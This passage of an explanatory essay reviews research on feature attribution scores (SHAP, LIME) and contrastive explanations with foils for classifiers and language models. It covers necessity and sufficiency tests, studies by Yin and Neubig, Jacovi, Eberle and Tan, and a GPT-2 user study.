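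More recent papers add negative results. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a regression model with chosen average outputs for every group of known features. SHAP scores depend only on these averages, so the model inherits the misleading scores of an earlier example. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two strongly correlated features have equal effects on the outcome, for any model that ranks one higher there is an equally accurate model that ranks the other higher. The proof also covers conditional scores. In the paper's simulations, the order flipped about half the time, however strong the correlation. This result limits what we can learn about the data from one model, but each ranking may still be correct for its own model.

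### Whether top-ranked features change the decision

Scores that poorly predict the effects of small changes might still identify the features that decide a yes-or-no outcome. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) test this in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, using two ideas from the theory of causation. A feature is *necessary* for a decision if changing it alone would reverse the decision, and *sufficient* if the decision would stay the same however the other features changed.

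In one of their examples, a model outputs yes if $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5, and all three features are 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the sum from 0.6 to 0.2 and changes the output to no, so $x_1$ is necessary. Setting only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.5, which still gives yes, so neither is necessary. No feature is sufficient by itself, since even $x_1$ contributes only 0.4. Against a baseline of zeros, Shapley's formula gives ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅙ to each of the others, the same scores as for the beetle's temperature and its two mutations. So a feature can have a positive score without being necessary, and the highest score without being sufficient.

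To measure how often this matters, Mothilal and colleagues took 200 test cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. For each case, they ranked the features with LIME and SHAP and requested up to eight counterfactual instances from two programs. They measured a feature's necessity by letting the programs change only that feature and recording the share of requested instances found. They measured its sufficiency by holding it fixed, letting all the other features vary, and recording how much this reduced the programs' success rate.

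On the German Credit data, which have 20 features, the necessity of each of the three top-ranked features was at most 50% and often below 30%. Changing the 17 lower-ranked features together almost always reversed the decision. Sufficiency was near zero on this dataset and on the Adult Income data, so holding a top-ranked feature fixed hardly ever prevented the programs from reversing the decision. The lending data were different because one feature, the lender's grade for the loan, dominated the predictions. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual instance, but sufficiency still stayed below 20% with the program that searches for varied instances.

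Some of these numbers make the scores look worse than they are. Changing seventeen features together offers far more ways to reverse a decision than changing one. The loan grade has only seven levels, so changing it alone can yield at most six different instances. When eight are requested, its necessity can't exceed 75%, regardless of the model. It's also unsurprising that no single feature out of 20 guarantees a decision. In a fairer comparison, the programs could change all three top features at once. Necessity rose but stayed below 100% when the researchers asked for more than one instance.

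The order of the features did better. Higher-ranked features were usually more necessary, except for LIME's second feature on the Adult Income data, which was education for most people. In a hospital dataset with over 200 features, the order was less reliable, and changing LIME's third feature produced more counterfactual instances than changing its first.

Mothilal and colleagues take a pluralist view, concluding that attribution scores and counterfactual instances give complementary information. This is fair, since neither LIME nor SHAP defines its scores as a measure of necessity. But a rejected applicant who assumes that the "most important feature" is the one to change will often be wrong, and the list of scores includes no warning against reading it that way.

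### Naming a foil for a language model

Language models are a natural place to test contrastive theory, because they choose each *token* (a word or part of one) from tens of thousands of alternatives. In an example from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". If we ask only why the model predicted "barking", standard methods usually give the highest score to the preceding word, "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" came next, but not why the verb was "barking". With "crying" as the foil, "dog" favoured "barking", and with "walking" as the foil, "stop" did.

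To get such scores, Yin and Neubig attribute a difference between two outputs:

$$q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)$$

Here $q$ is the model's output for a token, $y_t$ is the token it predicted and $y_f$ is the foil. This applies the earlier contrast between "cat" and "dog" for one photo to text. In methods that measure the effect of erasing a word, the word's new score is its score for the predicted token minus its score for the foil. Naming a foil therefore changes the scores only if some words affect the model's output for the foil.

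Sometimes the foil matters a great deal. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), who take their interventionist approach from Woodward, combine foils with interventions in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*. Their model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such models often rely on a shortcut and predict implication when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. The researchers removed the information about this overlap from the model's internal representation and measured

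$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}} - \frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}} + q_{\text{foil}}},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are now the model's probabilities before and after the removal. When the model had predicted implication, the removal reduced its preference for implication over "neutral" by 0.433, but its preference for implication over contradiction by only 0.006. Word overlap therefore explains why the model chose implication rather than "neutral", and hardly helps to explain why it chose implication rather than contradiction. A single importance score for overlap would hide this. The technique removes only information that a linear classifier could detect, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model never used the overlap in some other form.

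In other cases the foil makes little difference. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared scores with and without a foil for nine models. When the models sorted short biographies into five medical occupations, the rank correlation between the two kinds of scores was 0.88 to 0.93 for the three sizes of RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2, and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. When they classified film reviews as positive or negative, the correlation was above 0.99, perhaps because with only two classes, evidence for one is already evidence against the other.

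Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that explained the occupation in 100 biographies. They asked either why the text described the person as, for example, a surgeon, or why it described the person as a surgeon rather than a physician. People marked four words on average when the question included a foil, such as "physician" here, and eight when it didn't. But annotators agreed about as well across the two versions of the question as within each, and the models' scores matched human choices about equally well with and without a foil. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively.

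That conclusion is weaker evidence against van Fraassen than it seems, because he holds that context usually supplies the foil when the question doesn't state one. Someone who reads a series of medical biographies may well have the other medical occupations in mind. The shorter answers also fit contrastive theory. In one surgeon's biography, the annotators marked "medical degree" only when the question had no foil. Physicians have medical degrees too, so the degree doesn't explain why someone is a surgeon rather than a physician.

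*Contrast-CAT* (2025) explains text classifiers by comparing a text's internal activations with those of reference texts. Its explanations scored best when the references belonged to a different class from the text and worst when they belonged to the same class. This also favours the theory, since we would expect it if van Fraassen is right that every foil must be false. A reference with the same label as the text provides no contrast.

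In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study mistakes by small open models from the more recent Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families. They find the first wrong token in an answer, choose as the foil a token that would have made the answer correct, and attribute the difference between the two. In one example, the smallest Qwen3 model was told to write a travel plan without commas but soon wrote a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, but clearly did in a larger one.

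To check such scores, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens in 60 failures until the model's wrong choice changed. This took 1.7 tokens on average with their preferred method and 3.7 with the plain gradient. So these scores support some correct what-if answers, although the test compares attribution methods, not scores with and without a foil. For 12 failures they also tried three other foils each, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-ranked tokens stayed the same. The results may not apply to most failures, because they found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of them, depending on the task.

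An attribution can be ambiguous even with a foil, because a language model also takes as input the words it has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a model that has written "Le chien est" and continues with "noir", the French for "black". If all the preceding text counts as input, most of the credit goes to the French words. Most of the credit goes to the word "black" in the user's prompt if the question is which part of that prompt led to "noir". Both attributions can be correct, so a user has to know whether the method treats the earlier French words as separate causes.

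### Whether a foil helps people predict the model

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores are better at identifying the decisive word in a sentence. They first used pairs of sentences like "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", where grammar makes "teenagers" the decisive word. They scored each sentence as one divided by the decisive word's rank, so 1 is perfect. For GPT-2 on such sentences, naming the foil raised the average from 0.73 to 0.95 for the method that erases words. But when the decisive word came directly before the word to be predicted, naming the foil could lower the average, in one set from 0.98 to 0.60 for a gradient-based method. Methods that favour the last word score well on these sentences whether or not they identify the right reason for the prediction. The test also requires the model to rely on the words that grammar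 makes decisive.

They then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict GPT-2's behaviour. The students saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and said which one the model had found more likely. Each student worked through ten pairs of words, with 40 sentences for each pair. For each pair, the researchers chose at random whether the student saw no explanation or one kind of score, with or without a foil. The study produced 4,000 answers, about 800 for each condition:

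| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, with foil | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Naming the foil improved students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which was borderline significant (p = 0.050). Raw accuracy rose mainly in cases where GPT-2 was wrong, but in the statistical analysis, which allowed for differences between students and word pairs, the gain was in cases where GPT-2 was right, so it is unclear where the gain came from. For erasure, the share of explanations that students rated useful rose by 18 percentage points, far more than their accuracy did.

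These figures support contrastive theory only weakly and are barely relevant to Woodward's. The students saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess. To test whether scores support what-if answers, the researchers would have had to show the students the explanation for one sentence and then ask what GPT-2 would predict if a word in it were changed.
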